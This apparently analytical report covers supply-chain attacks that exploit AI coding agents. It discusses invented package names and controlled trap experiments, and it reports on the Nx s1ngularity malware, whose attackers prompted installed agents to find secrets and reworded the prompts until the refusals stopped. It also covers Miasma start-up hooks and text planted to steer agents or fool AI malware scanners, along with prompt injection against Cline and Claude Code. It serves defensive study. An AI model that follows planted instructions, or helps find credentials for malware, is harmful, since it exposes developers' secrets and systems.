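*Names Can Hurt* (2026) had a similar problem with smaller models that run on the programmer's own machine. Its classifier flagged 179 of 823 package names (21.7%) as invented, but only half of those were missing from PyPI, so the true rate was about 11%. The rest existed but had suspicious details, and several had names close to a well-known project's.

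Installing a package fails if nobody has registered its name. According to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, people registered about 1% of the invented names within six months. The rate was the same for names the study had accidentally made public and names it had not. Multiplying 1% by the rate of invention suggests that about one package mention in 2,000 to 2,800 is an invented name that someone will register within six months, though many of the people who register these names may mean no harm.

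That estimate is crude because an attacker would pick the names that models repeat most often. At least 23 of the names had already hosted malware that the registries removed, and someone registered another name with malware after the study's runs.

Agents also have more information to work with than a model answering a single question. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) gave seven models a project that used a common package but did not name it in the documentation. All seven worked out the right name from the code in every run.

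Some invented package names spread. A researcher registered one on npm and found that it had been downloaded from 237 repositories, according to daily.dev's *supply chain attacks take aim at your ai coding agents*, which summarises a May 2026 article. Amazon has also warned about the technique, SC Media reported. So far, the public evidence includes more warnings and test registrations than thefts.

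### Names that agents find in documentation

Many companies now publish files that describe their websites for AI systems, and coding agents use these files to find technical documentation. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes a test of these files by researchers at an Israeli startup, who scanned 6,214 web domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. They found 8,265 files, and 120 of them, each on a different site, pointed to a package or web domain that nobody had registered.

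The researchers registered a handful of these names and published harmless packages that sent back a report when a machine ran them. The first report came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour. A few dozen more followed, from startups and other Fortune 500 companies. The reports listed the chain of programs behind each install, which showed the involvement of coding agents, including Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

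This is better evidence than a laboratory test, because the agents were doing real work on company networks. It does not show whether a person approved the commands. A programmer who followed the same instructions would have installed the same package and had little reason to suspect it, since the name came from the vendor's own site. But people rarely read files written for machines, so a wrong name in one of them did little harm until agents began to act on it.

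### Lookalikes and untrusted sources

In the examples so far, the documentation was wrong by accident. Bagmar and Saraf tested what agents do when an attacker has altered it. Each test used an ordinary-looking Python project with a trap in its files. The agents always got the same request to set up the project, install its dependencies and check that it worked, with no mention of security.

The experiment tested nine combinations of harness and model, using Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot CLI, Codex and Cursor. It ran each combination 10 or 30 times on each trap. An agent passed only if it avoided or flagged the trap before installing anything.

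| Trap | How the nine combinations did |
|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a known package | All caught it in at least 29 of 30 runs |
| Plausible alternative spelling | From 2 of 30 (Cursor) to 30 of 30 |
| Package from an untrusted source, four kinds | Only Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught all four every time; the others each missed at least two in most runs |
| Version with a published vulnerability | None caught it in any of 30 runs |
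| Package suggested by an error message | All refused it every time |

Agents were thus good at spotting wrong package names but poor at spotting wrong sources. Bagmar and Saraf suspect the cause is training data, because security advisories are full of misspelt package names, while many companies have legitimate reasons to install packages from their own registries. Agents showed much the same weakness with sources in tests on npm and Rust's package system.

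In the tests of package names, agents installed the wrong package in 91 of 1,080 runs. They flagged the problem in 68 of those 91, but by then any install script would already have run.

The same model could catch an untrusted source in one harness and miss it in another. Opus 4.8 caught one such source in all 10 runs in Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI, with identical project files. Sonnet 4.6 did better in Copilot CLI on another source, catching it in all 10 runs there and missing it in all 10 Claude Code runs.

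Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to Claude Code's pause before a command and the second to the security guidance in Copilot CLI's built-in instructions. The experiment shows that the harness matters, but it does not isolate these causes, because the two products differ in many other ways. If the pause helped, Claude Code may lose some of that advantage as more people use auto mode.

Models often installed dangerous packages that they could identify when asked to review them. Sonnet 4.6 installed a malicious package from an untrusted source in 10 of 10 runs, then identified it every time when asked for a quick security review. Instructions to check sources raised detection of one hidden source from 0% to 93% across three OpenAI models, but did not improve detection of vulnerable versions, which the instructions did not mention. A separate instruction about versions fixed this in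 a test with Sonnet. Such instructions help only with the dangers they list, which is the main argument for automatic checks before an install.

These percentages do not estimate how often agents get compromised in practice, because the researchers built every trap and most traps had only one example. An agent that passed every test could still have installed the malicious TanStack versions in May, since they had the right name, came from the right registry and had no published vulnerability at first.

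### Attackers who write for agents

An attacker can also try to influence which package an agent chooses. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) turned harmless skills into malicious ones that kept their apparent purpose but steered a model towards a package of the attacker's choice. They measured the share of ordinary programming requests for which the model's output included that package as an import, an install command or a listed dependency.

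The altered skills raised this share substantially in several open models, including Llama 3.1, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder, and the skill scanners in the study had difficulty detecting them. These models are far weaker than the ones in leading commercial agents. Liu and colleagues also measured suggestions, not installs, so the experiment does not show whether a current agent would be more likely to recognise the package as unfamiliar or to install it without comment.

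PromptMink is a real campaign that may have targeted agents. Pezo (2026), in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, traces it to September 2025 and attributes it to Famous Chollima, a North Korean group. The attackers published bait packages that offered cryptocurrency functions and contained no malicious code, but depended on other packages that stole secrets. When npm removed one of the malicious packages in October 2025, the attackers published an identical replacement the same day. The bait packages stayed in place and kept whatever reputation they had built.

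Pezo counted 60 packages and more than 300 versions over seven months. The first versions of the malware stole configuration files that might contain secrets. Later versions gave the attackers remote access and copied whole projects. The campaign was still running in May 2026, when the security company Panther counted nine new packages in the first eight days of the month.

Pezo found two uses of the bait packages, both involving AI agents. In January 2026 a bot on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post about their work, mentioned that it had used one of the packages to create a cryptocurrency. On 28 February a commit to an automated trading project, co-authored by Claude Opus, added the same package. The package brought in malware that gave the attackers access to users' wallets and funds.

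Pezo cites these cases, the large number of packages and their boastful descriptions as evidence that agents may have been the real targets. This is plausible but unproved. Boastful descriptions also attract people. The commit record shows that Claude helped write the commit, but not whether Claude found the package or the user asked for it by name. Two cases are also too few to support the further claim that these packages fooled agents more successfully than people.

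The stronger point in Pezo's analysis is that attackers can test a package description on the same agent that victims use before publishing it, which is hardly possible with human targets. North Korean attackers have the patience to do this. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* links one such group to compromises of several popular npm packages and describes early attempts by attackers to probe AI-based code systems.

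### People also install without looking

Programmers install packages carelessly too. Bagmar and Saraf cite a study from before coding agents existed, in which packages with deliberately misspelt names on three registries received 45,334 installs in two weeks. They also cite research that found developers judge packages by reputation and don't review the code. Agents are probably already better than people at avoiding obvious misspellings.

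Bagmar and Saraf acknowledge that they had no human control group. They argue that an agent removes the chance for a person to read a command before running it. This matters only if people use that chance, and a programmer who has set up a hundred projects may paste the next install command without reading it.

A study of 117,062 dependency changes by Singla and colleagues comes closest to directly comparing agents with people. Agents selected versions with known vulnerabilities in 2.46% of cases, against 1.64% for people. That makes agents about one and a half times as likely to do so, though the difference is less than one percentage point. Agents and people may also have worked on different kinds of project. The comparison concerns known vulnerabilities, which are a separate problem from malicious new releases.

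A fair test would give programmers the same projects and traps as the agents, with some programmers working alone and others supervising an agent. It would count a trap as caught only if someone stopped the install, not if they warned about it afterwards.

The exposure formula needs different data, collected during ordinary work. Companies could record who or what started each install, how old the version was and whether the project had specified that version in advance. They would also need figures from before and after they adopted agents. An agent that only runs the installs its user would have run anyway leaves r unchanged. But r goes up if the agent tries three charting packages where a person would have tried one, even if it chooses each as carefully as a person would.

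## Malware that used the coding agents already installed

In August 2025, nine months before the separate intrusion that led to GitHub, attackers published malicious versions of Nx. The malware stole tokens in the usual way, but it also prompted any coding agents on the victim's machine to find more files worth stealing. The attack became known as s1ngularity, after the name of the public GitHub repositories where the malware posted what it took. Those repositories also contained the agents' output, so researchers could count how often the agents had helped.

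### How the attackers got Nx's publishing token

An attacker got in through a flawed automated check on the titles of proposed code changes. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* dates the check to the afternoon of 21 August, US time. A security researcher pointed out the flaw on social media about six hours later. Nx tried to remove the check the next day, but a copy remained accessible, probably on an older branch of the code, and the attacker used it on 24 August.

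The check copied each title into a script, so an outsider could write a title that the script would run as a command. Strumpflohner, writing for Nx in *S1ngularity*, explains that the script could also change the project's code, because Nx still had an old GitHub default that was tightened for new repositories in 2023. The attacker used that permission to start the release pipeline with an altered script, which sent out the npm publishing token. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, adds that the Nx team knew outsiders could run code through the check but thought their secrets were safe because the check itself held none.

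Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* (2025) reports an estimate that Claude Code generated the check that contained the flaw. But Nx requires a person to review every change, and Snyk describes a similar mistake in the pipeline of another project, Ultralytics, in December 2024.

On 26 August, the attackers used the stolen token to publish the malicious versions from outside Nx's pipeline. Those versions therefore had no provenance, unlike the TanStack packages of 2026, but npm did not require it and installed them as usual.

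Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available, mostly because they measure to different end points. In Kurmi's timeline, the first malicious version of the main package appeared at 22:32 UTC, and npm removed all the malicious versions of that package 4 hours and 12 minutes later, at 02:44. This fits the four hours that Strumpflohner gives. Other accounts give 5 hours and 20 minutes because they count until 03:52, when Nx cut off the compromised account. The shorter figure is more relevant to someone installing Nx.

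Some related packages seem to have stayed up much longer. *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack* (McCarty, 2025) lists 19 malicious versions of eight packages. The attackers had uploaded all the malicious versions of the seven smaller packages by 22:47. According to Kurmi, npm was still removing some of them at 10:20 the next morning, more than eleven hours later.

Nx had between four and six million installs a week at the time. Some victims were infected without requesting an install, because certain versions of the Nx Console extension fetched the newest Nx package to check its version number, and this was enough to run the malware.

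### What the malware left to the agents

The malware ran as an install script on Mac and Linux machines and did nothing on Windows. It collected the victim's GitHub and npm tokens, along with environment variables, which are settings passed to running programs and often include keys. It used the GitHub token to create a public repository under the victim's name and posted the data there. It also changed the victim's settings so that opening a new terminal window would try to shut down the computer, which drew attention to the infection.

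The malware used coding agents to search for other files. It checked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q's command-line agent, and started each one it found in a mode meant to skip approvals, with a prompt to list files that might hold secrets. The malware's own code then read each listed file and added the contents to the upload.

The malware looked for SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets only through the agents. This is easy to miss because several accounts list those files among the things it harvested. If a machine had no agent, the malware took the tokens and environment variables and left the rest of the disk alone.

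GitHub hid the repositories at 09:05 UTC on 27 August, more than ten hours after the first malicious version appeared. That left plenty of time to copy them. Attackers later used stolen GitHub tokens to make thousands of private repositories public.

### How often the agents helped

*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud security company Wiz, gives the most detailed account of how the agents behaved. Wiz found that more than 1,700 users had secrets leaked, and it obtained the data for over a thousand of them. GitGuardian (2025) did its own count, using the repositories it had captured before GitHub took them down.

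| Stage | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| At least one agent installed | About half of victims | 33% of machines |
| Agent refused the request | Almost a quarter of Claude interactions, fewer for Gemini | Some refusals, no rate given |
| Limits on folders stopped the search | Almost a quarter of Gemini interactions | Not measured |
| Agent produced a result | Data stolen in under a quarter of cases | 95 of 366 machines wrote the list |

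Most victims with an agent had Claude Code. About 15% of all victims had Gemini CLI and 5% had Amazon Q, and only 1% had all three set up. An installed agent was not always usable. Some Claude accounts had run out of credit, some agents had faulty credentials or connector settings, and Claude Code sometimes required approval before starting in the mode the malware had chosen.

The agents that did start could still refuse. Amazon Q, which runs on Claude models, refused about as often as Claude Code. Gemini refused less, but its default settings often kept it inside the folder where it started.

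Many searches that finished were useless for a similar reason. All three agents often searched only Nx's own folder and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files. An install script normally runs from inside its own package, so an agent that searched only the folder it started in would find little else.

These percentages can't be multiplied, because some are shares of victims and others are shares of one agent's runs. It is also unclear what Wiz counts as a case in its final figure. The files it saw came from 225 users, under a quarter of the thousand or more in its data. If the final figure is a share of all those users and half of them had an agent, nearly half of the users with agents had files taken. If it is a share of users with agents, it is close to GitGuardian's 26% (95 of 366 machines).

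The two companies also disagree on how many victims had an agent, although each had data on about a thousand victims. Neither explains how it identified agents, so one may have counted agents that were installed but never set up while the other did not.

### How much the agents added to the theft

Wiz counted over 20,000 files found through agents, but they contained fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets. Most of these secrets gave access to AI services, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, or to cloud platforms. Wiz had seen no successful theft of cryptocurrency, although the attackers' first request mainly targeted wallets.

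Wiz counted over 2,000 distinct secrets leaked in the whole attack and calls them all verified, which would put the agents' share below 5%. However, GitGuardian found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 repositories, and only about half of them still worked. Wiz's total may therefore include secrets that no longer worked, while its count for the agents covers only valid ones. As a share of the roughly 1,100 valid secrets GitGuardian found, the agents' portion could be as high as 9%.

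Both shares probably understate how effective the agents were compared with the direct theft. The malware needed a GitHub token to upload anything, so every victim in the data had already lost at least one secret to the direct method. The data can't include machines where an agent found valuable files but the malware had no token to upload them. Wiz notes that an unknown number of other users may have run the malware without any upload.

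Some of the secrets the agents found are also hard to test. A researcher can check an OpenAI key by sending a request to OpenAI's service, but cannot easily check a password for a database inside a company's network or an SSH key for an unnamed server. A count of valid secrets would omit these even if a thief could use them.

A share of secrets doesn't measure damage, either, because one cloud key with broad rights may be worth more than fifty tokens for personal projects. The malware also took secrets from environment variables, which often hold the same keys, and the data don't show how many of the agents' finds it already had. If there was much overlap, the agents added even less than their small share suggests.

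Wiz calls its sample representative of all victims, though it may be representative of those whose data reached GitHub. There is also no comparison group, because nobody searched the same machines with an ordinary script to see how many more secrets the script would have found.

### The attackers kept rewriting the request

The attackers changed their request to the agents several times during the evening, which suggests they were testing it on real victims. McCarty, head of research at Safety, analysed 11 of the 19 malicious versions, found four forms of the request and ran each on a Mac with Claude Code and Gemini CLI.

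| First uploaded (UTC) | Purpose of the request | Success with Gemini | Success with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:31 | Find wallets and credential files | 100% | 0% |
| 23:54 | List text files, presented as legitimate security work | 50% | 100% |
| 00:17 | List configuration and other text files | 0% | 20% |
| 00:37 | List configuration files, leaving out source code | 50% | 50% |

The table gives McCarty's summary. The percentages are rough, since each is based on at most about ten runs, and some don't match the detailed results. Claude found 89 files every time it ran the last request, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of 50%. Gemini wrote a list in only two of five runs on that request, and McCarty reports that it found nothing.

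Success here means that the agent produced a list of files, whether or not those files contained secrets. Claude's best result listed 181,071 files, mostly because the request covered almost any text on the computer. A list that long could have burdened the attackers, since the malware tried to upload every file on it.

The tests help explain the refusals during the actual attack. For 82 of the 252 minutes before npm removed the malware, the newest Nx release contained the first request. If installs were spread evenly over the 252 minutes and always fetched the newest release, and if Claude refused only the first request, about a third of Claude runs would have ended in refusal. Wiz counted almost a quarter, which is fairly close for a crude estimate.

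Wiz says that the second request's reference to security work led to refusals, but Claude carried out the request in McCarty's tests. Both may be right, since the same model can respond differently to the same words. GitGuardian suggests that refusals may be an unintended but valuable security control. They did protect some people, but the protection is weak because an attacker can remove it in an hour by rewording the request. Gemini's folder limit depended less than refusals did on the model recognising the request as harmful, but Gemini still searched outside its folder in one of McCarty's runs.

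### Whether an ordinary script would have done better

Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* argues that the attackers would have done better to generate the search code in advance and put it in the malware. They could have tested it first, and it would have done the same thing on every machine. No model could have refused to run it, and no AI company would have received a request that it could log and block. The article suggests that the attackers used agents mainly for the novelty.

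McCarty concludes that the Nx attackers limited their own attack by relying on AI for the file search. About half of the victims had no agent, so the malware never searched their files, whereas a script would have searched every machine. The TanStack malware of 2026 looked for SSH keys and cloud credentials without an agent. Only the Nx file search was limited in this way. The Nx malware took GitHub and npm tokens directly, so an agent's refusal did not protect them.

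Others see the use of agents as an escalation. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) describes an agent as a discovery tool that adapts to the victim's machine. It compares the attack to the old practice of misusing trusted programs already installed on a machine, which lets attackers bring fewer tools of their own.

McCarty's tests include a small example of such adaptation. Gemini's first search command failed because it did not suit the Mac, so Gemini rewrote it and finished the job. But Gemini had written the faulty command itself, and an attacker who had tested a script on a Mac would have found the mistake beforehand. The first request also specified where to look and what kinds of file to look for, which left little for the agent to work out. An agent's judgement would matter more if attackers asked it to understand a project and choose the credentials that open the most valuable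 systems, but these attackers never did.

A trusted agent still has only its user's access. In McCarty's test, the Mac's built-in protections blocked Gemini from many folders. Using an agent may help malware avoid detection, though, and Wiz gives several possible reasons. A request in plain English does not look like known malicious code, and the agent may write different commands each time. Security software may also treat an agent reading hundreds of files as normal. Researchers often study malware by running it on an isolated test machine, and they would miss this part of the attack if that machine had no agent installed.

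Those reasons are plausible, but the published evidence does not test them. Kurmi's employer, StepSecurity, ran one of the malicious versions in a build pipeline monitored by its own product. The product flagged the connections to GitHub during the install and recorded the malware requesting the GitHub token. Both belong to the ordinary part of the attack, so the test shows that using an agent doesn't hide the malware's other activity, but not whether the product would have detected an agent searching the disk.

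Ordinary code would therefore probably have suited the Nx attackers' purpose better than agents. Attackers have more reason to use agents where security software closely monitors unfamiliar programs but does not restrict agents, though it is unknown how many companies have this setup.

### Other malware that called on agents

Kurmi calls the Nx attack the first known case of malware turning developers' AI assistants against them in this way. A month earlier, in July 2025, someone tried a similar attack with a different aim, inserting instructions into Amazon Q's extension for the VS Code editor for the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The attacker made a mistake in the command that started the agent, and AWS said it had not run successfully in any customer's environment, according to Wiz.

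The same month, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported LameHug, malware that got commands from a language model on an outside service and then ran them. Such malware can work on computers with no agent installed, but it has to carry its own access key for the service, which can help defenders detect it.

Attackers used local agents for theft again in February 2026. The target was Aqua Security's scanner Trivy. The attacker described their GitHub account as an autonomous security research agent, but according to The Hacker News (2026), Pillar Security thinks a person directed the attack and used a language model to carry it out. After stealing a token from Trivy's build pipeline, the attacker published two malicious versions of its editor extension on Open VSX. These tried to start five agents: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub's Copilot CLI and Amazon's Kiro.

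This attack depended on agents much more than the Nx attack had. The extension prompted them to inspect the machine, collect sensitive information and send it out, whereas the Nx malware had used its own code to send the data out. The first version instructed the agent to send data through many channels, and the attacker had no reliable way to collect it. The second instructed the agent to save a report to a repository in the victim's own GitHub account. Socket, which studied both versions, thought the second prompt was so vague that the agent might create a private repository, which the attacker could not see.

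A theft also required the victim to have one of the five agents installed, and that agent had to accept the permissive mode and be able to reach sensitive files. The second version also needed GitHub's command-line tool to be logged in. Robert, on a personal blog, puts the exposure at about 34 hours and reports that no public repository with the expected name had been found. That suggests the second version gave the attacker little or nothing, though a search of public repositories would miss private ones and data sent by the first version.

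Malicious code in the extension gave the agents their instructions, and blocking that code would have stopped the attack before any agent started. Pillar Security's very different account, that the data was stolen by the developer's own assistant and not by malware, overstates how much has changed.

### How companies responded

Nx replaced stored npm tokens with trusted publishing. It now requires a person to approve each npm release with a second factor, and to approve any outside contributor's change before it can run in the pipeline (Strumpflohner lists the measures). npm turned off publishing by token for all Nx packages on the afternoon after the attack.

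Warning the victims was harder. Nx left notices in the public repositories the malware had created, but those repositories were in employees' personal accounts, where their companies did not see the notices. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations directly, and most said they had not known they were affected.

After the Trivy attack, Aqua removed the malicious extension and revoked the token used to publish it. NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail*, the US government's record of the vulnerability, tells users to remove the affected version immediately and replace their secrets.

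Security companies have also begun working on ways to detect the misuse of local agents. Google lists a credential stealer called QUIETVAULT that closely matches the Nx malware, including in its use of installed agents and public GitHub repositories. Splunk's *Analytics Story* gives companies material for detecting it. A company that follows this approach has to record which program launched an agent, as well as what the agent did, to distinguish agents started by a programmer from those started by an install script.

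By late 2026, several credential stealers were targeting agents' stored data directly. Malware can copy an agent's keys this way even if the agent would have refused to help. Gen Digital found one stealer, Amatera, that targets the agents Cline and Continue, and another, Remus, that targets Claude, Cursor and OpenCode. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reports a Symantec warning about a third.

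Google's threat researchers describe another use of agents by a criminal group that has compromised packages on npm and PyPI. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) reports that the group's malware adds or changes files in the hidden project folders that coding agents use, where a programmer is unlikely to notice them.

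## Projects that run hostile code when an agent opens or reads them

Everyone who downloads a project gets its settings folders along with its code. An attacker who can change the files in those folders can use them to reach the next person who works on the project. The attacker can plant a setting that runs a command as soon as an editor or agent opens the project, before any model has made a decision, or plant text that leads the agent to run a command itself. The worms of spring 2026 mostly used settings. An attack on the coding agent Cline in February 2026 probably started with planted text.

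### Start-up hooks in the Shai-Hulud family

A start-up hook is a setting that makes an editor or agent run a command automatically when a project or session opens. Teams use hooks so everyone works with the same tools and checks. The command runs with the user's full permissions. In Claude Code, it also skips the approval step that applies to the agent's own actions, as Fogel of Pillar Security explains in *Your agents answer to Hades* (2026), so the model has no chance to refuse it.

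Worms in the Shai-Hulud family were using such hooks by April 2026. On 29 April, attackers began the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign by publishing malicious versions of npm packages from the German software company SAP. The malware copied itself into every GitHub repository it could reach and added start-up hooks for Claude Code and the VS Code editor, according to The Hacker News' *SAP-Related npm Packages Compromised* (2026). Phoenix Security's *Mini Shai-Hulud* reports that the uploads ran from 09:55 to about 14:00 UTC, but a hook left in a repository could keep infecting machines long after that.

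Mend's *Shai-Hulud Strikes SAP* (2026) reports that the attackers also used an AI coding assistant's GitHub access to commit malicious code to a company's repository. An assistant's name on a commit would not prove this, because anyone can put any name on a commit they make. Fogel found that the author name "claude" on a commit from a later wave was a disguise.

On 19 May, attackers used a stolen npm maintainer account to publish malicious versions of many packages, including the AntV charting family. In *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents*, Carlsen-Phelan of the code-checking company Sonar describes how this version of the malware searched the victim's machine for other projects with Claude Code or VS Code settings and added its hooks to them. One bad dependency could therefore infect every such project on the machine. The SAP wave had used the same kind of hook three weeks earlier,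 although Carlsen-Phelan calls the AntV attack the first supply-chain attack to persist through agent sessions.

TeamPCP, the group suspected of the TanStack attack, had released Mini Shai-Hulud's code in mid-May, according to The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack*. Anyone could adapt it, so it is unclear who ran the later waves. A variant called Miasma appeared on 1 June in packages from the business software company Red Hat. Microsoft (2026) found that the attackers had published the packages through Red Hat's release pipeline, so, like the TanStack packages, they carried valid provenance. Another variant, Hades, reached PyPI on 7 June.

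Phoenix Security's *Miasma Worm Reaches Microsoft Azure and PyPI* counts four ways of starting the malware in the seven days to 7 June, and argues that each change exploited a blind spot that reports on the previous wave had left. On 8 or 9 June somebody published what appeared to be the whole Miasma toolkit. The risk-monitoring company Dataminr found that the toolkit targeted 15 coding agents.

| Wave (2026) | Reported size | Who counted |
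|---|---|---|
| SAP, 29 April | 4 npm packages | Mend |
| AntV, 19 May | About 323 npm packages | Carlsen-Phelan |
| Miasma at Red Hat, 1 June | 32 npm packages, with 95 versions listed | Microsoft |
| Other Miasma packages, from 29 May | 57 npm packages, over 286 versions | Dataminr |
| Hades, 7 June | About 37 PyPI releases | StepSecurity, cited by Fogel |

These figures describe what the attackers published, and none of them shows how many people were infected.

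### Why removing the package did not end the infection

The malware writes its hooks into the project, and uninstalling the infected package deletes only the package's own files, so the hooks remain. If a programmer removes an infected charting package and later opens the project in Claude Code, the hook runs the credential stealer again.

The infection could also spread to other people's machines without any package. With a stolen GitHub token, the malware listed every repository the victim could change and committed its hooks there. A colleague who downloaded and opened one of those repositories would run the malware, and the colleague's token could give it access to more repositories. Miasma added an identical commit to five repositories belonging to one developer, Ionut-Cristian Florescu, within 49 seconds. Thousands of projects depended on one of them, a component for displaying tables.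 Wiping the first victim's laptop would not have removed these copies, because they were on GitHub.

Branches are parallel versions of a project's code. Microsoft found that the Red Hat variant wrote only to unprotected branches and skipped each repository's default branch. This probably slowed the spread, because most people start from the default branch.

The malware also left programs running in the background. One kept checking the stolen GitHub token and would delete the user's files if the token stopped working, so revoking the token, the usual first response to a theft, could trigger the deletion. Fogel advises disconnecting the machine and removing the background programs before revoking the token, though this advice comes from reading the malware's code, not running it. Hive Security recommends checking agent and editor settings before opening any unfamiliar project.

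The number of machines the hooks infected is unknown. Fogel found about 88 sets of stolen credentials in about 55 repositories on two hijacked GitHub accounts. Both accounts went offline during the count, so the true totals were probably higher. Each set could have come from a build server, or from someone who opened a project or installed a package.

### The 73 Microsoft repositories

The most widely reported case of planted hooks was at Microsoft, and most reports overstated what was known. It began on 19 May, when attackers uploaded three malicious versions of Microsoft's durabletask package to PyPI within 35 minutes. Kurmi (2026) reports in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* that on 5 June someone used the same contributor's account to commit start-up hooks to the package's source repository. The commit's description mentioned a code change, but the commit added only settings and the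 malware. It was backdated to 2020.

Hours later, GitHub disabled 73 repositories across four of Microsoft's organisations on the site. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft's GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026) reports that the worm compromised all 73, and Fogel also writes that it reached 73, but Kurmi documents one malicious commit in one repository.

The number comes from OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft*, which lists every disabled repository with the time GitHub shut it off. GitHub disabled all 73 within 105 seconds, including code samples and the documentation for Windows drivers. OpenSourceMalware concludes that GitHub's automated system chose them by owner and not by signs of infection, and calls the link between the shutdown and the worm circumstantial. Kurmi's evidence makes the link much stronger for durabletask, but not for the other 72.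 The 105 seconds is only how long the shutdown took, though The Next Web interpreted it as the time GitHub needed to contain the attack.

Microsoft has published little about the incident. In a statement that Expert Insights added on 9 June, the company said it had temporarily removed "some repositories as we investigated potential malicious content", restored them all after review, and notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded content from them. The National CIO Review's *Microsoft Disables Dozens of GitHub Repos After Security Breach* notes that Microsoft did not say exactly how many repositories were affected.

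The first explanations were also unclear. GitHub's notice on the disabled pages cited a violation of its terms of service. Three hours after the shutdown, Wallen (2026) asked about one of the disabled repositories on Microsoft's support site, in *GitHub action `Azure/functions-action` down*, and a moderator blamed "an internal management issue". Other companies' pipelines used a build step in that repository to deploy software to Microsoft's cloud, and they failed while it was offline. The response to the attack caused these failures, which are the best-documented harm from the incident.

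The case also shows that a stolen account can stay useful for more than two weeks. The commit came seventeen days after the malicious packages, and OpenSourceMalware suspects that the attackers never fully lost their access in May.

### What agents add to automatic tasks

Editors could run tasks automatically before coding agents existed. *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* points out that the VS Code hook works without an agent. The SAP, AntV and Microsoft attacks all included such a hook, so a programmer who had never used an agent could have been infected. VS Code blocks automatic tasks in a new folder until the user agrees to trust the folder's authors, but Fogel thinks programmers usually agree out of habit when the repository belongs to their own company.

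Agents give attackers more ways to run code on a developer's machine. The commit to Florescu's repositories contained hooks for Claude Code and Gemini CLI, an automatic task for VS Code, an instruction for the agent in the Cursor editor and an altered test command. A developer who used an agent at the command line instead of VS Code was therefore also exposed.

Hooks in agents may also run more often. Claude Code runs them when a session starts or resumes, when the user clears the conversation, and when the agent shortens a long one, so a programmer might trigger the same hook several times a day without reopening the folder. Each run gives the malware another chance to restart and to collect credentials added since the last run.

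Claude Code also adds anything a hook prints to the text the model reads, so an attacker can use a hook to influence the agent as well as to run code. Fogel considers this less reliable than running code directly, because Claude Code labels the added text and the model may report a suspicious instruction to the user.

None of the published counts separates infections through VS Code from infections through an agent. The existence of more hooks doesn't show how many extra machines they infected.

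### Text that leads an agent to act

The Miasma commits included a text instruction for Cursor to run the malware as part of setting up the project. Unlike the hooks beside it, this instruction worked only if the model followed it. Fogel makes the same distinction for Hades, which carried code or instructions for fourteen agents and similar systems. A company can find hooks by searching for settings that start programs, but that search will miss an instruction written as an ordinary-looking sentence.

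Hades also contained text meant for AI models that check code for malware. In one version the text was meant to persuade the model that the file was clean, and in another to make a cautious model refuse to examine it. Fogel recommends using AI models alongside other kinds of scanner.

0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI, showed that a repository can lead a coding agent to run hostile code even if the repository contains none. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) dates the demonstration to 27 June 2026. The researchers had Claude Code set up a project it had just downloaded. When the setup produced an error, the agent responded by running a script from the project. The script fetched a command from elsewhere and ran it, giving the researchers control of the machine, as The Decoder's *Claude Code runs a GitHub repo's hidden malware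 without verification* describes. An attacker with that control could reach the developer's secrets, API keys and code, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding agents can be tricked into installing malware*.

SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* reports that the repository used in the attack contained no malicious instructions, so the OECD's AI-generated summary is misleading when it attributes the attack to hidden prompts there. Each step looked like ordinary setup, but someone who read the script closely might have wondered why it ran a command from outside the project.

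In Bagmar and Saraf's experiments, every agent refused to install a package suggested by an error message. This seems to conflict with 0DIN's result, but their error message named an unfamiliar package, while 0DIN's directed the agent to a script inside the project it had been asked to set up. An agent that refused to run any such script would be of little use for setting up software.

0DIN demonstrated the attack but did not measure how often it works on agents. A person following the same notes would have met the same error and might have run the same script. According to the threat-intelligence site OffSeq, the researchers recommend that agents show the full chain of setup commands before running any of them. In this case, the agent would also have had to show what the script was going to fetch.

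### An issue title and an unauthorised release of Cline

The Cline incident involved an agent running unattended in a build pipeline. Cline is an open source coding agent that runs as an editor extension or from the command line. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an agent based on Claude to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) filed on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could start this agent by opening an issue, and the issue's title became part of its instructions. The agent could also run commands.

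Khan, a security researcher, noticed the danger within days. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes testing the attack on a separate copy of the repository, where Claude followed the instructions in a title on every attempt. The agent had few GitHub permissions of its own, but it shared a cache (files that pipelines reuse to save time) with the pipeline that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who controlled the agent could leave altered files in the cache for the publishing pipeline to use, much as happened at TanStack three months later. That pipeline's publishing tokens also worked for ordinary releases.

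Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, tried to reach Cline three more times and published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and started replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. According to Cline's post-mortem (2026), the maintainers had checked an npm page that showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one.

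On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that they held working tokens for npm and Open VSX. Khan passed this warning on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked everything.

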